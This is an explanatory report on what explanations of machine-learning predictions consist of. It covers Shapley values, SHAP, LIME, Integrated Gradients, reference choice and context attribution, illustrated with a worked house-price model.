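# What an explanation of a machine-learning prediction consists of

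## The parts of an explanation

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. The data usually form a table. Each row, or instance, is one case, and each column, or feature, is one thing recorded about every case. An additional column holds the target, which is the quantity to predict. In a table of past house sales, an instance is one house, its feature values might include a size of 80 square metres, and the target is the price the buyer paid. Training searches for a function f whose outputs come close to the targets. Anyone can then apply f to a house that was not in the table. The same description covers classification, where f returns a score for a category such as "will repay the loan" instead of a price.

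Models are trained to fit data closely, so their predictions come without reasons. Sometimes people can read the reasons directly from f, but more often they cannot, because a random forest combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees and a deep neural network passes its input through millions of learned weights. In the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition), Christoph Molnar distinguishes two responses. Developers can restrict training to models that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a linear regression with few terms. Or they can train whatever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to produce a post hoc explanation. The distinction is not sharp. As Molnar notes in the chapter *Methods Overview*, multiplying each feature value in a linear regression by its coefficient and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, a standard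 post hoc way of scoring features.

A small model will serve as the running example:

price = 50 + 2·size + 0.5·size·park

Prices are in thousands of euros, size is in square metres, and park is 1 if there is a park nearby and 0 if not. The subject, which is the house whose prediction needs explaining, has 80 square metres and a park nearby, so the model predicts 50 + 160 + 40 = 250. Unlike most real models, this one fits on one line, so a reader can check any explanation of it against the arithmetic. It is still difficult to explain in one respect, because the last term multiplies the two features and its 40 cannot be attributed to either one alone.

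"A square metre adds 2 without a park and 2.5 with one" describes the whole model, while "Ten more square metres would raise this house's prediction by 25" describes a single prediction. A single prediction is often easier to describe than the whole model. In *Scope of Interpretability*, Molnar gives the example of a 100-square-metre apartment. Price may depend on size in a complicated way across the whole market, but almost linearly between 90 and 110 square metres. In the chapter *Interpretability*, Molnar reserves the word "explanation" for individual predictions, and this report does the same from here on.

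### Answers to why-questions

The working definition of an explanation, taken from philosophy, is an answer to a why-question. Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) that an explanation is therefore a different kind of thing from a proposition or an argument, since the same true sentence may answer one question but not another. In his scheme, as *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) sets it out, the question has the form "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is the topic and X the contrast class. The answer has the form "because A", and A must be true and relevant to P. A relevance relation determines what counts as relevant, and it varies with the kind of reason the questioner wants.

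Van Fraassen illustrates this with a story about a tower. A guest asks why its shadow has to be so long that it reaches the terrace at tea time. The owner cites the height of the tower, the course of the sun and the laws of trigonometry. A housemaid later gives a different explanation, saying that the owner chose that height so that the shadow would cover the terrace every evening. Similarly, someone who asks "Why did the model predict 250?" may want the arithmetic or the history of how the numbers got into the formula.

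Critics have found the relevance relation too loose. *Explanation from Specification* (2020), which applies van Fraassen's scheme to the outputs of software systems, reports the objection that the theory doesn't specify what counts as a relevance relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, it is uncontroversial that interests decide which facts people want explained, but harder to accept that interests also decide whether A explains P. The objection is somewhat weaker in machine learning, because an explanation method has to define its relevance relation as a formula before it can compute anything. However, much of the literature is a dispute over which formula to use.

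Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought the why-question definition into the study of AI, along with criteria for a good answer, which a later section covers. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but need not describe how it was made. An estate agent who defends the figure of 250 by pointing to comparable sales has justified it, whether or not those sales affected the model's output.

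Some researchers doubt that the usual outputs of explanation methods are explanations. Many of these outputs are simplified models that approximate the original one. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare them to a "do it yourself kit" because a practitioner can use one to work out what would happen if an input changed, or why one outcome occurred and another did not, but still has to do that work. The comparison seems right, and it also applies to a bare list of scores, which becomes an answer only when it addresses a question someone has.

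### Two forms and four parts

Post hoc explanations of single predictions mostly take two forms, which Molnar describes in *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. One relates an instance's feature values to its prediction, and the other consists of a set of data instances. A feature attribution is an explanation of the first form that lists one score per feature value. For the subject, it could read: "Compared with a 60-square-metre house with no park nearby, for which the model predicts 170, the larger size contributed 45 and the park 35." An example-based explanation, which is the second form, could read: "The two most similar houses in the training data, of 78 and 83 square metres and both near a park, sold for 246 and 255."

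Explanations can also have parts other than feature values and instances. *Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) adds a model-based category to the feature-based and example-based ones, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adds scores for a network's internal components, such as neurons. But feature values and instances are the units that non-researchers are most likely to recognise.

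Whatever its form, an explanation of a machine-learning prediction has four parts: an output and something to compare it with, a set of units, a link between the units and the output, and a selection for a person to look at. The output, its comparison, and the link correspond to van Fraassen's topic, contrast class, and relevance relation.

The comparison is easy to overlook because people often leave it unsaid. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask "Compared to what?" and call the answer the reference. The reference may be an input of all zeros, the average instance, instances drawn from the training data, or something built for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. In *Human-friendly Explanations*, Molnar notes that a visitor to a house-price website might want a comparison with their own house, another listing, or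 an average house in the neighbourhood.

An expected value alone does not determine the reference. Suppose the owner of the subject house expected 200 and asks why the model predicts 250. The model predicts 200 for a 60-square-metre house near a park, and also for a 75-square-metre house without one. Size accounts for the entire gap of 50 if the reference is the 60-square-metre house, but the park accounts for most of it if the reference is the 75-square-metre house. Both comparisons are legitimate, and the owner has not specified which one to use.

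The units of an explanation are feature values or training instances. For a prediction f(x), a method may assign a score φᵢ(x) to each feature i or a score ψⱼ(x) to each training instance j, in the notation Zhang and colleagues use for both. They argue that the methods behind the two kinds of score share most of their techniques: changing something and observing the output, following gradients (rates of change), or fitting a simple linear approximation. The practical difference is the number of scores, since the subject has two feature values and a training table may have a hundred thousand rows.

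Explanations differ most in what the link means. It may be a score, a weight (the share that a training label has in a prediction written as a weighted sum), a similarity, or the effect of a removal. "Removal" can refer to two operations. Removing the park from the subject means setting park to 0 and running the same formula again, which lowers the prediction from 250 to 210. Removing a past sale from the training table means deleting its row and training again, which may change the numbers 50, 2 and 0.5.

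Similarity involves neither operation, and whether it explains a prediction depends on the model. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts by finding the k most similar training instances and averaging their targets (or, for categories, taking the most common one), so listing those instances explains the prediction completely. The house-price formula contains no training instances, so although the two similar houses may make 250 look reasonable, they are not part of its calculation.

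Three explanations of the subject, split into their parts, look like this:

| Part | Feature scores | Similar houses | Removal of past sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and comparison | 250, against 170 for a smaller house with no park | 250, often with no stated alternative | 250, against the prediction after retraining |
| Units | size = 80, park = 1 | training instances | training instances |
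| Link | contribution in thousands of euros | closeness in size and park | change in the prediction |
| Selection | both scores | the two nearest houses | the sales with the largest effect |

An explanation can include every feature when there are only two. With two hundred, it has to leave most of them out, and Molnar advises giving one to three reasons even if the world is more complex. People fill in what is missing with their own assumptions, though. In the user study of *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants who saw feature scores took the sign and size of a score as evidence of which way to change that feature. The scores do not support this, because a negative contribution from the current value does not show how the prediction would change if the value rose. Participants also assumed that a pattern they saw for one applicant would hold for others.

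### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose an explanation of a predicted house price gives the park a score of 35. A homeowner could take this to mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence. The first, about what the model computes, is that its output depends on the park. The second, about how the model came to be this way, is that it learned this from what past buyers paid. The third, about what causes prices in the world, is that a new park would make a house worth more.

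Only a claim about what the model computes can be checked by running the model. The standard for such a claim is faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's computation, regardless of how convincing it sounds. For the house formula, checking the claim requires only arithmetic.

Claims about why the model came out this way concern the training data and the training procedure, which feature scores do not cover. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), a study of how to explain puzzling features in text classification, describes a model of product reviews that treats the word "fit" as a sign of a negative review. A feature score shows this association but does not explain it. The explanation is that people mention fit when a product did not fit, but do not bother to praise one that did. Testing this explanation requires examining the training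 instances. Nematov and colleagues describe example-based methods as aiming at causal links between training data and model behaviour. This is true of methods that estimate the effect of removing instances, but a list of similar houses does not show such a link by itself.

The textbook chapter *Explaining Predictions* retells the best-known warning against reading a model as a description of the world. Caruana and colleagues built a model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was quite accurate, and it assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma because hospitals had treated them more aggressively and fewer of them had died. Asthma did lower the model's predicted risk, but it does not make pneumonia less dangerous, and a hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the prediction would have put them in danger.

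Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations will not close this gap. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so even perfecting both would not show how the phenomenon itself works. The house example supports their argument. Parks might raise prices in one city, while in another they have no effect but happen to lie in districts with good schools. The two cities could produce identical sales tables, and therefore identical models and explanations. Only outside evidence, such as prices before and after a new park opens, could distinguish them. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if independent theory or evidence gives some reason to take it seriously.

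Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for computing feature scores. They found that about 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about relationships in the data. They then tested this practice on simulated data, where they knew the true relationships. The scores often got the direction and relative strength of effects right on average, but some were badly wrong, even when the model predicted well. Correlated features were the largest source of error. Another was that equally accurate models can rely on different features; when such models agreed in their scores, the scores were more likely to match the true relationships.

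*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), by contrast, defends using models to learn about real phenomena, provided the explanation method fills in unknown feature values only with values that occur alongside the known ones. This conflicts with Oh and Jin less than it seems to. Freiesleben's dissertation sorts explanations by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon, and separately by whether they are associative or causal. It presents its methods for inference about phenomena as methods for finding associations. For example, a good model can help establish that houses near parks sell for more, which is an association. Oh and Jin object to the further claim that the park is the reason for the higher prices.

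## Dividing a prediction among the feature values

Feature attribution is easiest for a linear model, which multiplies each feature value by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose for a moment that the house-price model were

price = 50 + 2·size + 30·park

and that the houses in the table averaged 70 square metres, with 40% of them near a park. The average prediction would be 50 + 140 + 12 = 202, and the subject's prediction would be 50 + 160 + 30 = 240. Each feature's contribution is its weight times the distance of its value from the average, which makes 2·(80 − 70) = 20 for size and 30·(1 − 0.4) = 18 for the park. Together they account for the whole gap of 38.

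In *Explanations of Model Predictions with live and breakDown Packages*, Staniak and Biecek point out that giving size the full product, 2·80 = 160, would make its contribution depend on where the feature's scale begins. For example, if a model multiplies the year of construction by 0.5, the year contributes 1,000 for a house built in 2000. In an equivalent model that counts years since 1990, it contributes 5. The distance from the average year is the same on both scales.

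Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call an attribution method additive if its explanations have the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

In the formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, zᵢ is 1 when feature i keeps the subject's value and 0 when it takes the reference value, φ₀ is the output for the reference, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. When every zᵢ is 1, g(z) should equal the model's prediction for the subject, a property called local accuracy. For a linear model, one set of scores makes g correct for every combination of zeros and ones. Most other models have no such set, so a method has to decide for which combinations g may be wrong.

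### When features interact

In the running example, price = 50 + 2·size + 0.5·size·park, the amount each square metre adds depends on whether there is a park, so size has no fixed weight. If the reference is the 60-square-metre house without a park, the prediction exceeds the reference price by 250 − 170 = 80, and this is the amount to divide.

The obvious method is to switch one feature at a time back to its reference value and record how far the prediction falls. Shrinking the subject to 60 square metres lowers the prediction to 200, so size scores 50. Taking away the park instead lowers it to 210, so the park scores 40. These scores add up to 90, which is 10 more than the gap. The surplus comes from the product term. The park adds an extra 0.5 for each of the subject's additional 20 square metres, and this 10 disappears when either feature is switched back, so both scores include it. If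 we start from the reference house and switch one feature at a time forward, size scores 40 and the park 30, and neither score includes the 10.

Switching one feature at a time can also miss contributions entirely. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives the example of the logical expression 1 OR 1, which equals 1. If someone hides either value alone, the result is still certain to be 1. This test therefore assigns no contribution to either value, although the two together determine the result.

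### Averaging over all orders

Switching the features to the subject's values one at a time, and leaving each one switched, always accounts for the whole gap, but the division depends on the order. If size goes first, the prediction rises from 170 to 210 and then to 250. If the park goes first, it rises from 170 to 200 and then to 250. The 10 from the interaction is added to the contribution of whichever feature goes second.

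One option is to settle on a single order. The breakDown package by Staniak and Biecek picks one greedily, starting in one of its versions with the feature that moves the prediction most. For the house this puts size first and gives 40 to each feature. They argue that the greedy result is easier to interpret than an average, but the park's extra 10 is then purely a consequence of its place in the queue. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, avoids the choice by averaging over all orders:

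| Order | Size | Park | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, then park | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Park, then size | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Average | 45 | 35 | 80 |

The general formula needs a value function v. For any set S of features, v(S) is the model's output when only the feature values in S count as known, minus the output when none do. In the house example an unknown feature takes the reference house's value, so v is 0 for the empty set, 40 for size alone, 30 for the park alone and 80 for both. With n features in a set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

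φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three features there are six orders. A given feature comes first in two of them, last in two, and directly after each of the others in one, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With two features both weights are 1/2, and size gets ½·40 + ½·(80 − 30) = 45.

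Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N), which here is the gap of 80.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets 0.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof in their survey. Any value function is a sum of pieces, each of which adds a fixed amount once all the feature values in some set are present. In the house example there are three pieces: 40 for size, 30 for the park and 10 for having both. Within each piece, feature values outside the set get zero by the dummy axiom, and those in the set get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By additivity, the shares from each piece are then summed, so size gets 40 + 5 = 45 and the park gets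 30 + 5 = 35.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave each feature value an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, reasoning that the interaction would not exist without it, and then proved that the result equals the Shapley value. They compared each prediction with the average over all possible instances, counting every combination of feature values equally. In the OR example, the expected result is 3/4 when both values are hidden and 1 when either is visible, so the two values share the difference of 1/4 equally and get 1/8 each.

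They also showed how the scores can reveal what different models have learned about the same case. Two of their models, a decision tree and a random forest, classified an animal as a bird. According to the scores, the decision tree relied only on the animal's feathers, while the random forest also relied on its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair.

Seven years later, Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the name most practitioners now use for these scores. They showed that six existing explanation methods all used the additive form above, and proved that, for a fixed value function, only Shapley values combine that form with three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that any feature absent from the simplified input gets a score of 0. Consistency means that a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the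 feature adds at least as much as before to every set.

The theorem does not determine the value function, and different references or treatments of unknown features lead to different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's expected output given the known feature values, then approximated it by assuming that features are independent.

The axioms seem reasonable, but they do not make the interaction visible. Consider a second model, price = 35 + 2.25·size + 35·park. It also predicts 170 for the reference and 250 for the subject, and its Shapley values are also 45 and 35. But taking the park away from the subject lowers the prediction by 35 in this model and by 40 in the original. The score of 35 is therefore a share of the gap, and finding out what would happen without the park requires running the model. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension, the Shapley-Taylor index,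 that scores pairs of features separately. For the house, the scores would be 40 for size, 30 for the park and 10 for the pair.

### Computing Shapley values

Exact computation requires v for every set of features, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly twenty features, which make about a million sets. Beyond that, practitioners either estimate the values or exploit the structure of the model.

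Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate Shapley values by sampling. To score size, their algorithm draws a random order of the features and a random instance. It replaces the instance's values with the subject's for every feature before size in the order. It then runs the model twice, once with the instance's own size and once with the subject's, and records the difference between the two predictions. The average of many such differences approaches the Shapley value.

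For a model that outputs probabilities, estimating a feature's contribution to within 0.01 of its true value with 99% probability takes about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case, however many features there are. In experiments, about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably small error. The total number of samples grows with the number of features, and explaining one prediction of a slow model on a medical dataset with 279 features took more than an hour on a laptop.

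Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores together. It runs the model on a sample of feature sets and fits g to the outputs by weighted linear regression. A set with k of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ (n choose k) · k · (n − k) ]

This weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, so g has to match the reference and the subject exactly. For the house, φ₀ must be 170 and the two scores must add up to 80. Subject to that, the regression makes the scores as close as possible to 40 for size alone and 30 for the park alone. The solution is 45 and 35, each 5 above its target. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the Shapley values if it includes every set. If it includes only a sample of sets, the result is an estimate, but it needs fewer runs of the model than sampling each feature separately.

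For decision trees and random forests, a later method called TreeSHAP avoids sampling. It passes information about all feature sets through the branches at once, so its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. Because the scores are additive, a feature's score for a sum of trees is the sum of its scores for the individual trees.

### Fitting a simple model around one instance

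LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a year older than SHAP and starts from a different idea. A complicated model may behave almost linearly close to the subject, so a linear model that imitates it there can serve as the explanation. The method needs only the ability to run the original model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

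1. Describe the subject as a list of parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text, with a 1 for every part.
2. Create perturbed copies by changing a random selection of the ones to zeros, which removes those parts.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the subject.
5. Fit a linear model with few terms to the recorded outputs, counting heavily weighted copies more. Its coefficients are the scores.

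In symbols, the explanation ξ(x) of a subject x is the simple model g, from a class G of candidates, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how poorly g approximates f near the subject. It is the sum, over all copies z, of πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the list of ones and zeros that describes z. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any linear model with more than K non-zero coefficients, so an explanation can contain at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly is intractable, so they choose the parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by ordinary least squares.

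LIME's best-known example is a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of posts held back from training, but LIME's scores for one post showed that the prediction rested on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The 94% accuracy did not reveal that the classifier would probably have done much worse on text from other sources.

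The house example shows how LIME relates to the Shapley value. It has only four copies: the subject (250), the subject without its park (210), the subject at 60 square metres (200), and the reference (170). Suppose the weights are 1 for the subject, ½ for each copy with one change and ¼ for the reference. The best linear fit then gives about 46.7 to size and 36.7 to the park. These add up to 83.3, and the fitted model puts the subject at 248.9 instead of 250, so local accuracy fails. As the reference's weight shrinks towards zero, the scores approach the 50 and 40 of one-at-a-time switching. With Kernel SHAP's weights, they become the Shapley values, 45 and 35. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME because its weights come from a rule of thumb and no principle connects them to the resulting scores.

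For tables, some versions of LIME fit the linear model to the original feature values instead of to ones and zeros. Staniak and Biecek do this in their live package, which perturbs one feature at a time by drawing a new value from the data. Near the subject, such a fit would give 2.5 for size and 40 for the park. The 2.5 is a rate per square metre, so comparing it with the 40 or adding the two makes no sense. A reader of LIME scores therefore needs to know which version produced them.

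Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, if the model curves sharply even close to the subject, no linear model will imitate it well there, though readers can notice this from the size of the remaining error. Second, the list of parts may be unable to express the real reason for the prediction. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no selection of image regions can convey.

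### Following a path from the reference

Neural networks allow a third method because their gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input, take little computation. At the subject, the house model's output rises by 2.5 per square metre and by 40 per unit of park. Multiplying each rate by the subject's distance from the reference in that feature gives 50 and 40, which add up to the same 90 as before.

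A gradient describes how a function's output changes only very close to a point, which can make it useless as a score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

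Their method, Integrated Gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight line from the reference x′ to the subject x. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the subject. To apply this to the house, treat park as a number that can take any value from 0 to 1. Along the line, size is 60 + 20α and park is α. The gradient for size is 2 + 0.5·park = 2 + 0.5α, whose average over the line is 2.25, and 20 · 2.25 = 45. The gradient for park is 0.5·size = 30 + 10α, whose average is 35, and 1 · 35 = 35. These are the Shapley values again.

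The scores always add up to the gap, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the features' separate effects, and together the steps take the output from 170 to 250.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree for the house because its features interact only through a product, and moving both features at the same pace splits the 10 from that product evenly. They do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a reference of (0, 0) and a subject of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all the way along the line, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and that seems right. Raising x₂ above 1 makes no difference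 to the output, which supports the first result, but leaving x₂ at 0 would have kept the output at 0, which supports the second.

The Shapley value averages over paths from the reference to the subject that change one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients uses a single straight path that changes the features together. Any path between the two gives scores that add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the straight path by proving that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave four sets of axioms that single out the method within a defined class.

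In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the gap. With 20 points, the scores for the house are 45.25 and 35.25, which total 80.5. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features, since each gradient computation covers all of them. This matters for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, where a single Shapley order would take 10,000 runs of the model.

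However, the method requires a model with usable gradients, which rules out decision trees because their output changes in steps and their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The path also passes through inputs that may not exist, such as a house with half a park.

### What counts as a feature

All of these methods divide an output among a list of units, which someone has to choose. In a table, the units are the columns. In an image, the model's inputs are pixels, but a single pixel means little to a person, so Ribeiro and colleagues group neighbouring pixels of similar colour into regions called super-pixels and turn a region grey to remove it. Sundararajan and colleagues score every pixel, usually against a black reference image, and display the scores as a picture. They also applied their method to a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, using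 atoms and pairs of atoms as units. For one molecule, bonded pairs accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

For text, the units may be words, sentences or tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The units can also combine different kinds of input. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) studies a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures. It computes Shapley values for image patches and question tokens to find which ones push the model towards the answer it would favour from language alone.

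Scores for small units do not directly give scores for larger ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores between tokens to get sentence scores. One can instead remove a whole sentence and measure the effect. The two methods can give different results because the words in a sentence may interact, just as size and park do. Averaged scores also no longer add up to the output.

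When a language model answers a question about a set of documents, the most useful units to score are often passages of those documents. This task is called context attribution. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a method closely related to LIME. It splits the documents into sentences, deletes random selections of them, and computes how probable the model's original answer is after each deletion. It converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model's output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It then fits a sparse linear model to the converted values and uses the coefficients as the sentences' scores. The method needs relatively few deletions because usually only a few sentences matter for a given statement. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which were mainly responsible for the answer.

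Even 32 additional runs per answer take a lot of computation for a large model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that reduces this computation by using the model's attention weights. The model computes these weights anyway, and they govern how much it draws on each earlier token. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and only some of them track the passages that matter. AT2 learns how much to rely on each head from deletions on a set of training examples. It can then score the passages behind a new answer without deleting anything. Its scores were about as good as those from methods that make many deletions for every answer, and it used a fraction of the computation. AT2 can also score parts of the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer.

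These methods need the probability of the original answer, which some commercial models do not provide. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, instead let the model write a new answer after each change and measure how similar it is to the original. Their method first scores whole sentences, then divides only the most interesting ones into phrases or words, which limits both the number of runs and the length of the explanation.

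Redundancy causes the same problem here as in the OR example. If two web pages state the same fact, deleting either one changes nothing. *MaxShapley* (2025), which aims to divide credit among the sources behind an AI search engine's answer, handles this with Shapley values. A language model first rates how well each source supports each key point of the answer. The value of a set of sources for a key point is the highest rating among them, so two equally good sources share the credit equally. This value function is simple enough that the Shapley values can be computed exactly, and the method used less than 6% of the tokens of a brute-force calculation. However, the method's scores measure how well the sources support the answer, and a source may support an answer without having affected it.

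A harder case arises when the model has already learned the fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in an old version of a programming library. If the model already learned this in training, deleting the passage has little effect, and the passage's score can be close to zero. They tested four methods, including ContextCite, on models before and after additional training on relevant material. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the passage rankings before and after this training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

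Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a reader who wants to check the answer may overlook the passage that confirms it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that a statement that came from training should not be attributed to any passage. These positions concern different questions. A low score can be accurate when the text made little difference to the output, but a reader can find out whether the text supports the answer only by reading it.

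## What feature scores depend on and when they mislead

The scores of 45 for size and 35 for the park add up to 80, the difference between the subject's prediction of 250 and the prediction of 170 for a 60-square-metre house with no park nearby. If the reference is instead a 100-square-metre house near a park, for which the model predicts 300, the scores must add up to −50. Both houses are near a park, so the park scores 0 and size scores −50. The model and the subject are unchanged, but size now has a negative score, and the park appears not to matter even though it adds 40 to the subject's prediction.

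### The choice of reference

Many implementations of gradient methods use an input of all zeros as the reference. For the house, this reference has zero square metres and no park, and its prediction is 50. The gap is then 200, and the Shapley values are 180 for size and 20 for the park. Size gets most of the gap because the reference is a house that cannot exist. For images, an input of all zeros is usually a black picture. Every Integrated Gradients score contains the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′), so a black pixel scores 0 against a black reference, even if the model recognised a cat by its black fur.

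The average instance is less extreme but may not exist either. If the houses in the table average 70 square metres and 40% are near a park, the average house has a park value of 0.4, which no real house can have. The model predicts 204 for it, but this can differ from the average of the model's predictions. Suppose the houses near parks average 85 square metres and the others 60. The average prediction is then 207, because the houses whose price gets the extra 0.5 per square metre are larger on average.

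A third option is to compare the subject with many real instances and average the scores. Every comparison then starts from a house that exists, but positive and negative contributions can cancel. Averaged over the two houses above (60 square metres without a park and 100 with one), size scores (45 − 50)/2 = −2.5 and the park scores 17.5. Size looks almost irrelevant, although it moved the prediction by 45 or more in both comparisons.

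Averaging also makes a score depend on how common a value is. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss a model that adds two independent features, each either 1 or 2. If 90% of instances have a 2 for the first feature and only 10% have a 2 for the second, an instance with a 2 for both gets a score of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Janzing and colleagues defend this result, which earlier researchers had called a violation of symmetry because the model treats the features alike. They argue that the value farther from its average contributes more to the output's distance from the average. This is right if the question is why the prediction is unusual. But an owner who wants to know why a neighbour's house got a higher prediction needs the neighbour's house as the reference.

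### Treating a feature as absent

Computing v(S) requires a number for every feature outside S. A single reference house supplies these numbers, but with a whole table of houses there are two main rules for choosing them:

- The interventional value function fixes the known values and draws the unknown ones from the table regardless of the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- The conditional value function draws the unknown values only from instances that share the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

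Subtracting the average prediction from the result of either rule makes the value of the empty set 0, as in the previous section. Suppose we know only that the subject house is near a park. The interventional rule averages over houses of all sizes, whose mean size is 70 square metres, and gives 50 + 2.5·70 = 225. The conditional rule averages only over houses near parks, whose mean size is 85 square metres, and gives 50 + 2.5·85 = 262.5. The rules agree when features are independent.

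Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show how this difference affects the scores. Two yes-or-no features are always equal, and each is 1 for half of the instances. The model uses only the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Both features are 1 for the subject.

| Known values | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
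| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional rule, x₂ never changes the output, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1 too, so whichever feature comes first in the order gets the full 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, each feature scores 0.25.

This appears to contradict the dummy axiom, which gives a score of 0 to any feature that adds nothing. Janzing and colleagues point out that the axiom applies to v, and the conditional v does change when x₂ becomes known. Because the model f does not depend on x₂, and users of the explanation care about f, Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional rule is correct. They treat the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. Setting one input by hand leaves the others unchanged, so the right average is over the others' usual joint distribution. On this view, Lundberg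 and Lee's approximation, which amounts to the interventional rule, was better than their conditional definition, and attempts to "improve" it would make the scores worse.

Because the interventional rule ignores the relation between features, it can run the model on a 30-square-metre flat with seven bedrooms. No training instance constrains the model's output for such a flat, but that output still enters the score. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dilemma in which the conditional rule requires an additional model of how the features are related, while the interventional rule runs the original model outside its data. The paper treats both as serious problems with using Shapley values as measures of importance.

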